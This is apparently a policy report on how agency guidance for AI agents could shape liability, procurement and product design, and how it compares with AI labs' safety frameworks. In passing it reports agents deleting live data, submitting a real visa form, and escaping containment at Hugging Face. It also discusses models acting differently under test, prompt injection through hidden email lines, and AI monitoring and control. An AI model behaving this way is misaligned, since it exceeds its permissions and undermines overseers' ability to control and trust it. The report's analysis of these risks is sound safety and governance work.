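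The firm would have a weak defence, at least in the US, if it argued that everyone else gives agents broad access too. The claim may be true, since Crowell & Moring cites a Gartner finding that only 13% of organisations think they have adequate governance for their agents. But in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboat owners lost barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand's court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

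A harder case is a firm that took the wrong kind of precaution. Crowell & Moring describes a technology company whose agent deleted live business data while trying to fix a problem. The company had told the agent in its prompt not to guess or run destructive commands. A court might once have accepted that instruction as reasonable, but *Careful adoption* recommends human approval for such deletions, so a customer who lost data could cite it to argue that a written instruction was not enough.

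Regulators have already used voluntary guidance in this way for ordinary cyber security. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' payment data. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never explained what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case continue, partly because the FTC had published a non-binding guide that advised against several of Wyndham's alleged practices. The guide had given Wyndham a fair chance to know what the FTC expected.

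Companies worry that authorities will apply this reasoning too broadly. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, quotes a CISA official encouraging all organisations to use CISA's directives as best practice. Wiley Rein calls the deadlines in BOD 26-04 "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may misread them as a patching schedule for everyone. A three-day deadline for federal agencies is weak evidence of what a small company could reasonably manage. Least privilege is a fairer benchmark because it allows for differences between organisations.

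Guidance can also protect a defendant. Crowell & Moring advises companies to check their agents against the threats in the frameworks that *Careful adoption* recommends, and says this may help create a "defensible record". The record helps only if the company acts on it. If a risk assessment finds that an agent has excessive access and nobody removes that access for a year, the assessment would be useful evidence for the other side.

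Some US states offer firmer protection. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. *Careful adoption* is not on Ohio's list of recognised frameworks. The October practices may be more useful to a company seeking this defence, because NIST, NSA and CISA link many of them, including least privilege, to specific parts of the Cybersecurity Framework.

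Insurers can turn advice into a condition of cover by asking about it on an application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a company's cyber policy, arguing that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask whether any agent has standing access to all mailboxes, and a company that wrongly answered no could later lose its cover.

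A defendant would have good arguments against treating *Careful adoption* as a standard of care. It carries a disclaimer, never defines "low-risk", and makes so many recommendations that almost every organisation will have missed some. The claimant must also show that the lack of a precaution caused the loss. A failure to use mutual TLS, for instance, is irrelevant if a genuine agent sent the contracts to an attacker.

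The disclaimer is probably the weakest of these arguments. It protects the agencies from claims by readers who followed their advice, but a court could still find that a firm had received a clear warning. The argument about the number of recommendations is stronger, and claimants would respond to it by relying on the few points on which nearly all the agencies agree, above all least privilege.

Enforcement of the guidance on agents by courts, regulators and insurers is still mostly a prediction. Crowell & Moring's alert cited no judgment, fine or refused insurance claim based on the guidance, but it appeared less than three weeks after *Careful adoption*. A court ruling would require a suitable incident and a claim that reached judgment instead of settling, which can take years. Insurers can act much faster by adding a question about agents at the next renewal.

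## From guidance to contracts and products

A company that sells AI agents can ignore voluntary advice more easily when its customers don't insist that it follow the advice. The agencies' guidance can therefore change products without having legal force, if it becomes part of contracts and the other things that suppliers already respond to.

| Route | What the supplier has to do | Weak point for agents |
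|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Keep specific promises to one buyer | The buyer may discover a breach only after an incident |
| Certification | Pass an assessor's check | The next model update may change the agent that the assessor saw |
| Buyer's questionnaire | Answer security questions before the sale | The supplier describes its own product |
| Technical standard | Build to a shared specification | Developers may skip the optional parts |
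| Product default | Ship the product with a safe setting | Users can switch it off |

### The Pentagon's AI security rules

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is probably the customer best placed to impose security terms. Congress gave it two instructions on AI security in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. The act became law on 18 December 2025, more than four months before *Careful adoption* was published.

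The first instruction covers the department's own systems. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the secretary of defence 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks and attacks through suppliers, and provide for adopting "industry-recognized frameworks". The secretary also had to send Congress a report on current practices and gaps by 31 August. Section 1512 doesn't require the department to publish either document, so outsiders may not find out whether it met the deadlines.

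The second instruction, in the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the secretary to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to change the defence purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors must follow the framework. This applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI for the department. The strictest requirements, meant for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

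Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only deadline was for a progress report to Congress, also due by 16 June. The department had apparently published neither the framework nor the rules by early December 2026.

Crowell & Moring said in May that *Careful adoption* "may well inform" these requirements, because Congress wants the department to draw on existing security documents and few of those deal with agents. That prediction is reasonable, but section 1513 fits the agencies' older AI guidance better because the section ties the level of security to the risk of someone stealing or tampering with the AI. An agent that deletes the wrong backups because it misunderstood a request has not been stolen or tampered with. The framework must also cover monitoring and incident reports, which leaves some room to address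 this kind of failure. Congress also told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the strictest advice, such as keeping agents to low-risk tasks, seems unlikely to become a contract term.

Congress wanted the department to build the framework onto existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. A July memo from the Department of War (2026) refers to a 13 July decision to suspend the move to CMMC's second phase. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the phase was due to start on 10 November, and the department is reviewing how to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security. Phase two would have required many contractors to use outside assessors instead of assessing themselves. An AI framework built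 on CMMC could therefore have strict requirements but weak checks on whether contractors meet them.

Contracts can also loosen limits on how AI is used. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned contract language permitting "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. This term covers how the Pentagon may use a system rather than how it secures an agent, but it shows that a powerful buyer may use its position to remove a supplier's restrictions.

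### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, has moved faster than the Pentagon. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that GSA published a first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June. The final text is in force as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that skips formal rulemaking at first. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it took effect on 19 October and lasts until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, turns it into a formal rule. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

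The clause expressly covers agents. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an "agentic system" or a similar product that handles government data. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November.

Suppose a federal agency buys the office assistant from the earlier examples under this clause. The vendor then has several duties that *Careful adoption* could only recommend:

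- It has to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- It has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the assistant's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints.
- It has to accept the government's right to test the model and to suspend its use at any time.
- If compliance depends on how the agency sets up the product, the vendor has to supply the instructions and technical means.

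The duty to report weaker guardrails is useful because a vendor can change the behaviour of every customer's agent overnight by updating its model. But a week is a long time to wait for the report, since an agent that takes 400 actions a day could take 2,800 under the weaker limits before the agency hears of the change.

The clause would probably not stop the agency from giving the assistant access to every mailbox. It is mainly meant to control what suppliers do with government data, so the agency is still responsible for applying least privilege internally.

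No known contract clause, at GSA or elsewhere, cites *Careful adoption* by name. The guidance cannot have prompted the GSA clause, because the first draft of that clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared eight weeks before the guidance. The draft already covered AI capabilities in general. Crowell & Moring note that it would have required contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident. That might be too short for incidents like the false visa applications, which became public up to five months later.

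Companies that sell AI had a more visible effect on the text. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". In the final clause, subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data, and fully open models are exempt from some requirements on foreign control. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) also notes that GSA made changes industry groups had requested.

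Nvidia's argument is convincing for data leaks, because a subcontractor that never receives the data can't leak it, but it is weaker for agents. A company that trains a model may never see the agency's emails, yet its training largely determines how readily the model follows a hidden instruction in one of them. The prime contractor remains responsible for the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it can't retrain another company's model.

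### Cloud approval and NIST's controls

FedRAMP bases its approval of cloud services on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, including the least privilege controls, so a provider must show that it limits access within its own service. Approval provides little information about the access a customer later gives to an agent running on that service.

FedRAMP's main policy on AI has been to approve it sooner. In August 2025 it began to give priority to AI assistants for everyday use by federal workers, provided that they offered business features such as role-based access and kept customers' data separate. This change did not create separate security rules for agents.

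NIST could add such rules through its own catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. In the same month, it began work on "overlays", which adapt those controls to particular kinds of AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST's testing centre also launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The overlays are probably the most realistic way for the agencies' advice to reach American suppliers, because federal agencies and FedRAMP already use the catalogue. A supplier would receive a new version of a familiar list of controls instead of a separate document with more than a hundred recommendations.

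### Britain, Australia and Germany

British public bodies buy many cloud services from a government catalogue called G-Cloud. To get a listing, suppliers answer questions based partly on the NCSC's cloud security principles, for example about how they authenticate users. A supplier with poor answers may lose sales. If the NCSC wrote similar principles for agents, the questionnaire could include questions based on them.

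The NCSC also backs Cyber Essentials, a certificate that many central government contracts require. It covers five basic controls, including limits on user accounts. The certificate applies to a vendor's own IT rather than the software it sells, so a vendor can hold it while selling an agent that requests far too much access.

In Australia, assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate check cloud services against its Information Security Manual, and each department then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Any controls for AI agents that the Directorate added to the manual would directly become part of these assessments. The government's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses that buyers can copy into contracts.

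Germany relies more on auditors. The BSI's C5 catalogue sets security criteria for cloud services, and an independent auditor reports on whether a provider meets them. A type 1 report covers the design of the provider's controls on a given date, while a type 2 report covers how they worked over a period of months. Federal bodies use C5 when they buy cloud services, and German law requires a C5 report for services that process certain health data.

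In 2021 the BSI added AIC4, a catalogue for AI cloud services with criteria for robustness, data quality and explanations of a model's output. Few AI services could act on their own then, so an auditor would need further criteria to judge whether an agent can approve a payment. Even in a type 2 report, good results from the first months may not apply to the agent now on sale if the vendor replaced the model twice during the audit period.

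### Bills of materials and buyers' questions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations consult CISA's advice on the software bill of materials (SBOM) when they buy agents. According to TechInformed, CISA describes an SBOM as a detailed inventory of software components. A basic SBOM lists each component's supplier, name, version, identifiers and dependencies.

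The inventory is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw. For example, after researchers found the flaw in Langflow, the package for building AI pipelines, a buyer with SBOMs could have searched them for the affected version instead of asking every vendor and waiting for replies.

An ordinary SBOM describes code, but an agent also depends on a model. The G7's cyber security working group, with the German and Italian agencies leading the work, has therefore developed an AI version that also covers models and datasets.

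| Part of the assistant | Ordinary SBOM | What the AI version adds | What the buyer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Code libraries and their versions | Little | Who can change it, and how quickly the vendor fixes flaws |
| Language model | Often nothing, if another company hosts it | Name, version and origin | Whether the version can change without notice |
| Training data | Nothing | A description of the datasets | Whether anyone checked for tampering |
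| Remote MCP server | Only the code that connects to it | At most, the existence of the service | Who runs it, and what data it receives |
| Access rights | Nothing | Nothing | Which mailboxes it can read, and where it can send messages |

The last row matters most because two copies of the assistant could have identical SBOMs even if one can read only a single calendar and the other can read every mailbox in the firm.

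An SBOM supplied at purchase can also go out of date, because it won't list packages that the agent downloads later while running. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools and agents may load new packages dynamically, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. Keeping the inventory accurate therefore requires following the agencies' separate advice to allow only approved tools and versions.

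Buyers can't always insist on an SBOM. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement for software suppliers to confirm that they followed secure development practices. Each US agency now decides what assurance it wants, including whether to ask for an SBOM. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, will require makers of covered software to draw up an SBOM from December 2027, although they won't have to publish it.

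A buyer can get more from *Careful adoption* by turning its recommendations into questions for vendors. The agencies suggest this when they tell vendors and operators to consult the advice for developers while choosing agents. It is better to ask a vendor to show the assistant being blocked from sending a message to an unapproved address, and the resulting log entry, than to ask whether the vendor follows the Five Eyes guidance. Almost any vendor can say yes to some of the guidance. A vendor can't easily fake the demonstration with a policy document, and a buyer without a security team can understand the result.

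### Whether the guidance has changed products

A product may match the guidance because its maker followed it, because the maker and the agencies both drew on older ideas such as zero trust, or because the agencies described what companies were already selling. A change is therefore good evidence of influence only if it came after the guidance, cites it or matches it closely, and was not already planned.

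| Product | Relevant change | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Maintainers were already planning a mid-2026 release when the NSA reviewed the November 2025 version | No clear evidence of influence |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft announced separate identities for agents in May 2025 | Fails, a year too early |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | Amazon released a preview in July 2025 | Fails, over nine months too early |
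| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI had internet access off by default in the cloud version by June 2025 | Fails, nearly a year too early |
| Claude Code | Anthropic added a sandbox in October 2025 and an automatic approval mode in March 2026 | Fails, both too early |

The MCP case is the least certain. The protocol's maintainers had been tightening its authorisation rules for at least a year before the NSA published its sheet. In June 2025, they required servers that use authorisation to check that a token was meant for them. Further changes in that direction would therefore be weak evidence of the sheet's influence. A binding rule on token expiry, or on fresh approval when a tool changes, would be better evidence if the proposal first appeared after 20 May 2026 and referred to the sheet. The maintainers discuss proposals in public, so such a reference should be easy to find.

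The identity products match the guidance very closely, since they give each agent an identity that administrators can manage and cut off. But they were on the market or in preview before the guidance came out. The guidance may still help to sell them, because a security manager can now cite it when asking for the budget, but that would influence buyers rather than the design.

The companies that make coding agents seem to have responded mainly to their own users. Anthropic introduced its automatic mode, in which a model screens proposed actions, after finding that users approved almost every permission prompt. This mode is only partly in line with *Careful adoption*, because it reduces pointless approvals but also lets a model make some of the decisions that the agencies want designers to fix in advance.

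The test will miss some influence. A bank's security team might read the guidance and press its vendor for shorter-lived credentials, which the vendor might release without mentioning the bank or the agencies. Companies may also change products because they expect future advice. Even so, nobody has shown that the 2026 guidance changed a major agent product.

Reports of specific flaws have a clearer effect. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run their own code on a developer's machine. The security company Oligo published research on it in 2025, and the developers fixed it in version 0.14.1. The effect is obvious here because the developers had one bug to fix and a way to check that it was gone.

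An agency can also change products by writing software. In 2000, the NSA released SELinux, which restricts what each program on a Linux computer can do. It later became part of Linux, and Android now enforces it by default. The NSA recommends SELinux in the MCP sheet as one way to confine an agent's tools. Few of the sheet's readers have to do anything difficult to benefit from SELinux, whereas a firm that wants signed MCP messages may have to build the feature itself. A tested, free component for issuing temporary agent identities might help small firms more than another document.

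### What the agencies take from industry

The evidence for influence in the other direction is much stronger. The NSA's MCP sheet cites 25 works. Eight come from the MCP project and nine from technology and security companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Docker. Four are research papers, one is a news article, and two come from non-governmental bodies that publish security advice. The only government source is *Careful adoption*, which the NSA co-wrote.

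One of those two bodies is CoSAI, an industry coalition whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The NSA notes that CoSAI had raised closely related concerns about agents connected through MCP. The other body is OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses.

*Careful adoption* also refers readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for help in identifying threats. ATLAS is not purely an industry source, because MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

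The influence test gives a better result for OWASP than for any of the products. In December 2025, about five months before *Careful adoption*, OWASP published a list of the ten main risks of agents, including abuse of identity and privilege, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and "rogue agents". *Careful adoption* covers all four of these and links to the OWASP project that produced the list. The agencies may have planned to cover the same subjects anyway, so the test doesn't prove that they copied OWASP, but most of the ideas were available earlier in OWASP's list.

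The agencies have good reasons to use these sources. Companies run the products, and outside researchers can attack them openly and publish the results. The NSA's examples involving WhatsApp and GitHub both came from Invariant Labs, a security company that had built working demonstrations. Other researchers can repeat a demonstration, so its value doesn't depend on trusting the company.

Commercial interests may still affect which problems get attention. A security company has more reason to study flaws its product can detect than flaws a buyer could avoid for free. Some of the most sensible advice in *Careful adoption* is to simplify a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent, but a vendor seems unlikely to pay for research on that.

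### The guidance as marketing

Security vendors have an obvious reason to use the NSA's name in their marketing. The NSA anticipated this and states in the sheet's disclaimer that the guidance "shall not be used for advertising or product endorsement purposes". It also states that a reference to a commercial product does not imply that the US government recommends it.

The NSA made this position harder to maintain by naming four tools that scan for insecure MCP servers: MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity. The list helps security teams that don't know where to start. It also lets each tool's maker truthfully say that the NSA mentioned its product, which a hurried buyer could mistake for a recommendation.

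A vendor who claims that the NSA sheet *requires* its product is wrong. The sheet creates no requirements, and the NSA says organisations can follow most of its advice with standard software. Such a claim is a sales pitch and very poor evidence of what the NSA wants. It would be especially weak from a vendor of MCP-aware security proxies, which inspect traffic between agents and tools, because the NSA writes that these proxies "remain limited and are still maturing" and tells readers to use them with caution.

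Consultancies can make the same mistake about *Careful adoption*. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) tells organisations to treat it as a "baseline requirement, not optional reading", and a firm that relied on this summary would believe it had a duty it doesn't have. The summary also attributes to the agencies a list of five risk categories that begins with a larger attack surface, "privilege creep" and prompt injection. The agencies' own list of five is different and doesn't include prompt injection.

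Statistics in coverage of the guidance need similar care. TechInformed cites a survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% had experienced agent-related incidents within a year. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, commissioned the survey. The figures may be accurate, and forgotten agents are a real problem, but the company benefits if the figures alarm readers. A buyer should at least ask what counted as an "agent" and an "incident" before using the numbers to justify a purchase.

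## Where agency guidance and the labs' safety frameworks agree and conflict

The companies that train the most capable AI models write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they then apply. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, two months before CISA and the NCSC released their joint guidelines. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The agencies' advice on agents has not yet been used this way.

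### The three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 8 July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Two of its four thresholds are about chemical and biological weapons, and the other two are relevant to agents.

One of these covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic worries about sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where an agent could influence how the next model is trained.

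The other threshold is for AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI probably caused the pace of progress to double. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of models normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

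Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

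OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra on 1 September 2026, for hacking ability. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", so the rating depends on what it can do as an agent.

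OpenAI is rewriting this framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of it dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thinks it fits the systems it builds. The Hugging Face incident exposed one weakness in the framework, which requires extra safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical by July, so those safeguards did not yet apply when its agents broke out.

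Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is also built on capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter frontierrisk, reports that the April update merged the risks from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) with the risks from automated AI research, and raised the standard of protection against theft, including by insiders. The reviewer considers the update an improvement but calls its new governance section thin.

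### Codes for a model's behaviour

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, bases the model's behaviour on faithfulness to human intent. Instructions are usually the clearest sign of that intent, but OpenAI wants more capable models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight.

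Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter about control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

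The visa incident, in which Anthropic's model submitted a real form instead of a practice copy, shows how Microsoft's rule differs from OpenAI's approach. Under Microsoft's rule, the model would have reported that it couldn't finish. OpenAI's approach should also have led it to stop, but only if it correctly judged that nobody testing a practice form wants a real application. Microsoft's rule is easier to check, although it would produce agents that give up when a sensible employee would find another way.

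### How the documents compare

NIST, NSA and CISA's October practices for AI companies come closer than any other agency guidance to the subject of the labs' safety frameworks. Most of the other guidance has a different focus.

| | Agency guidance | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Model Spec and Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | An agent with its tools and access; since October, also a lab's test environment | Models, some of them used only internally, and the safeguards around them | Models and their safeguards | Models and their safeguards | A model's behaviour |
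| What triggers a safeguard | A use, especially one with wide access or irreversible effects | A capability, or in one case how the company uses the system | A capability rated High or Critical | A capability level | Nothing; the rules always apply |
| Main danger | Break-ins, leaks and disrupted services | Global catastrophe | Mass casualties or huge economic damage | Severe harm from misuse or misaligned models | A model that departs from what people want or escapes their control |
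| Who decides | The organisation that runs the agent | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company | The company writes the rules, and the model applies them |
| Who checks | The operator's own staff, plus outside auditors for labs | The board, a trust and, in some cases, outside reviewers | A committee of the board | Mainly the company itself | Mainly the company itself |
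| Who is told | Affected parties, government and the public | Staff, the board, the trust and, with redactions, the public | The public, when a model comes out | The public, and governments in some cases | The public can read the rules |

An organisation can satisfy the agencies' guidance but not the labs' frameworks, or the reverse. An office assistant with access to every mailbox in a firm breaks the agencies' central rule on access, but it might run on a model far below every threshold in the labs' frameworks, which cover global catastrophes rather than leaked contracts. A model like Astra triggers OpenAI's strictest rating even if it only summarises public web pages inside a locked sandbox, a task the agencies would probably call low-risk.

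Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is the exception, because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. A power company's security team could apply much the same test to its own agents by considering the risk of a blackout instead of a global catastrophe.

### Measures both sides recommend

Agency guidance and the labs' frameworks overlap most on the practical steps organisations should take. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's new safeguards, many of which would fit into agency guidance unchanged.

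| Measure | Agencies | Companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks | Anthropic has "access controls for trusted users" | The agencies stage by task, and the company stages by customer |
| Adversarial testing | NIST, NSA and CISA want tests "with humans and SI systems" | Anthropic uses "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence" | The agencies focus on the limits around an agent, while Anthropic's list is about misuse by people |
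| Access limits | NIST, NSA and CISA allow only "what is necessary to perform intended tasks" | OpenAI has changed its systems to "reduce standing privileges" | Very little |
| Incident response | NIST, NSA and CISA want ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" activity | At OpenAI, teams "are expected to pause the activity" if they can't rule out a serious breach | OpenAI sets a time limit |

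The term "red-teaming" covers both searching for jailbreaks and testing whether a hidden line in an email can hijack an agent. In October, Anthropic finished a project to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared the system with bug bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, in which it paid outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. The project tested filters for biological weapons, so the result doesn't show customers whether a hidden instruction can hijack an agent.

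Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than the agencies' guidance on access in one respect. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to restrict how far their own staff, "up to and including the company’s CEO", can get round the rules on using a model. The October practices are mainly about agents, but they do direct companies to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

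OpenAI's time limit could let an agent keep working for about an hour after the company's monitoring picks up concerning activity. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. That is quick for an organisation, but agents that are already attacking another company can do a lot in an hour, so blocking unapproved network traffic still matters more than the time limit.

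### Training as a safeguard

Two documents contradict each other only if one organisation can't follow both. Many apparent conflicts between agency guidance and the labs' safety frameworks are not contradictions in this sense, because the documents are written for different readers.

The labs count a model's training among its safeguards. OpenAI lists alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, alongside monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its case on misalignment. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly and has gone unnoticed, a claim based partly on tests of how the models behave. The NCSC, by contrast, warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model.

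The disagreement is easier to see as a multiplication:

chance of harm = chance that the agent attempts something harmful × chance that the limits around it then fail

If an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000, and the limits fail once in every 100 attempts, harm follows in one task in a million. The agencies' advice amounts to assuming that the agent attempts harm in every task, which raises the chance of harm to one in 100, and asking whether the organisation could accept that.

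The labs have good reason to work on the first number, because limits can't stop harm that looks like the agent's proper job, such as a fraudulent payment by an agent whose role is to approve payments. Training also makes a measurable difference. In Gray Swan's competition, prompt injections succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one.

The agencies have a good reason not to trust a figure made by multiplying the two numbers. The first number comes from tests, and an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk report. The two numbers may also be linked, because a model that is good enough at deception to pass its tests may also be good at getting round limits. In that case, the multiplied figure is far too low.

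The two positions are compatible, since a company can both train its models carefully and restrict them strictly. They would conflict if a company gave an agent wider access because it trusted the training. Anthropic's policy does not rule this out. It calls for a safety argument that combines restrictions, monitoring and evidence about behaviour, but sets no minimum for any of them.

### Agents sold for long unsupervised work

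AI companies sell agents that can work for hours on one job, and they compete on how long their agents can work. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Longer tasks carry more risk, other things being equal. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1% over the ten actions of a simple booking and about 33% over 400 actions.

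But a long task can be low-risk. A coding agent might work all night on a copy of a program, with no access to customer data or the live system, and a programmer could review the changes in the morning. Even if the changes are unusable, the firm loses only one night's work. A single action by an agent that can wipe the live database could do much more damage. The companies can also point out that the customer decides what the agent may access.

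Most of this conflict arises because the guidance and the frameworks are written for different audiences. The labs' frameworks cover whether a company may release a model, and the low-risk rule covers what a customer does with it, so a model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still be a poor choice for handling patient records.

When a vendor encourages customers to hand over sensitive work to agents, customers can't follow both the vendor's sales pitch and the agencies' guidance. The agencies also want evidence before an agent gets more autonomy, while vendors by default offer the autonomy and let customers find out what works.

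### AI systems as monitors

The labs rely mainly on AI systems to monitor their agents. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies have little choice because of the amount of data. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models.

The arithmetic supports Painter. At the earlier rate of 400 actions per agent per day and 30 seconds per check, a lab with 1,000 agents would need over 400 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If AI systems referred only one action in a thousand to human reviewers, four or five people could check them all, spending five minutes on each.

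The agencies want people not to depend on AI monitors alone, though they don't ask them to read everything. OpenAI's arrangement partly meets this concern because automated systems pass serious alerts to staff, and people decide whether to continue.

Gaps in monitoring were a more basic problem than whether people or machines did it. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped in July, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools and had learned that isolated environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A rival that skipped it could run more agents on the same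 hardware, which is an argument for requiring such monitoring of everyone.

A lab can follow both its own approach and the agencies' advice if people handle the serious alerts and some limits work without any AI model. Removing those limits because the monitors seemed good enough would go against the advice.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to partner with "independent external auditors and evaluators". Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside organisations, but critics say they rely too heavily on a few little-known ones, such as METR and Redwood Research. Johnson reports that these critics ask why the companies don't hire established cyber security or incident response firms.

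The companies have since given evaluators more access but have not changed the type of evaluator they use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is a commercial start-up rather than a non-profit, but all four specialise in AI and none is a conventional security firm.

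Specialists in AI evaluation are the better choice for some questions. An incident response firm can establish which flaw an agent used, which servers it reached and what it copied. But the firm has probably never had to find out why a model tried to leave its test environment, or whether the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers need to know how evaluations of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and few people outside this small field have that knowledge.

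The critics are right that the work also needs security firms' expertise. The October practices cover evidence, shutdown and network controls, which these firms have dealt with for decades. They also have more staff than a small non-profit that may be working for two or three labs at once. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it would be sensible to use both a security firm and a non-profit.

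Anthropic also sets conditions on reviewers' independence. It rules out organisations with a financial stake in the company and individual reviewers with close personal ties to its staff. It also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic "and similar companies" continuing to work with them. That last condition is hard for a specialist to meet, because most of the companies it could review are AI companies. A large security firm has other customers, but it may hope to sell other services to the lab it reviews, which could also affect its independence.

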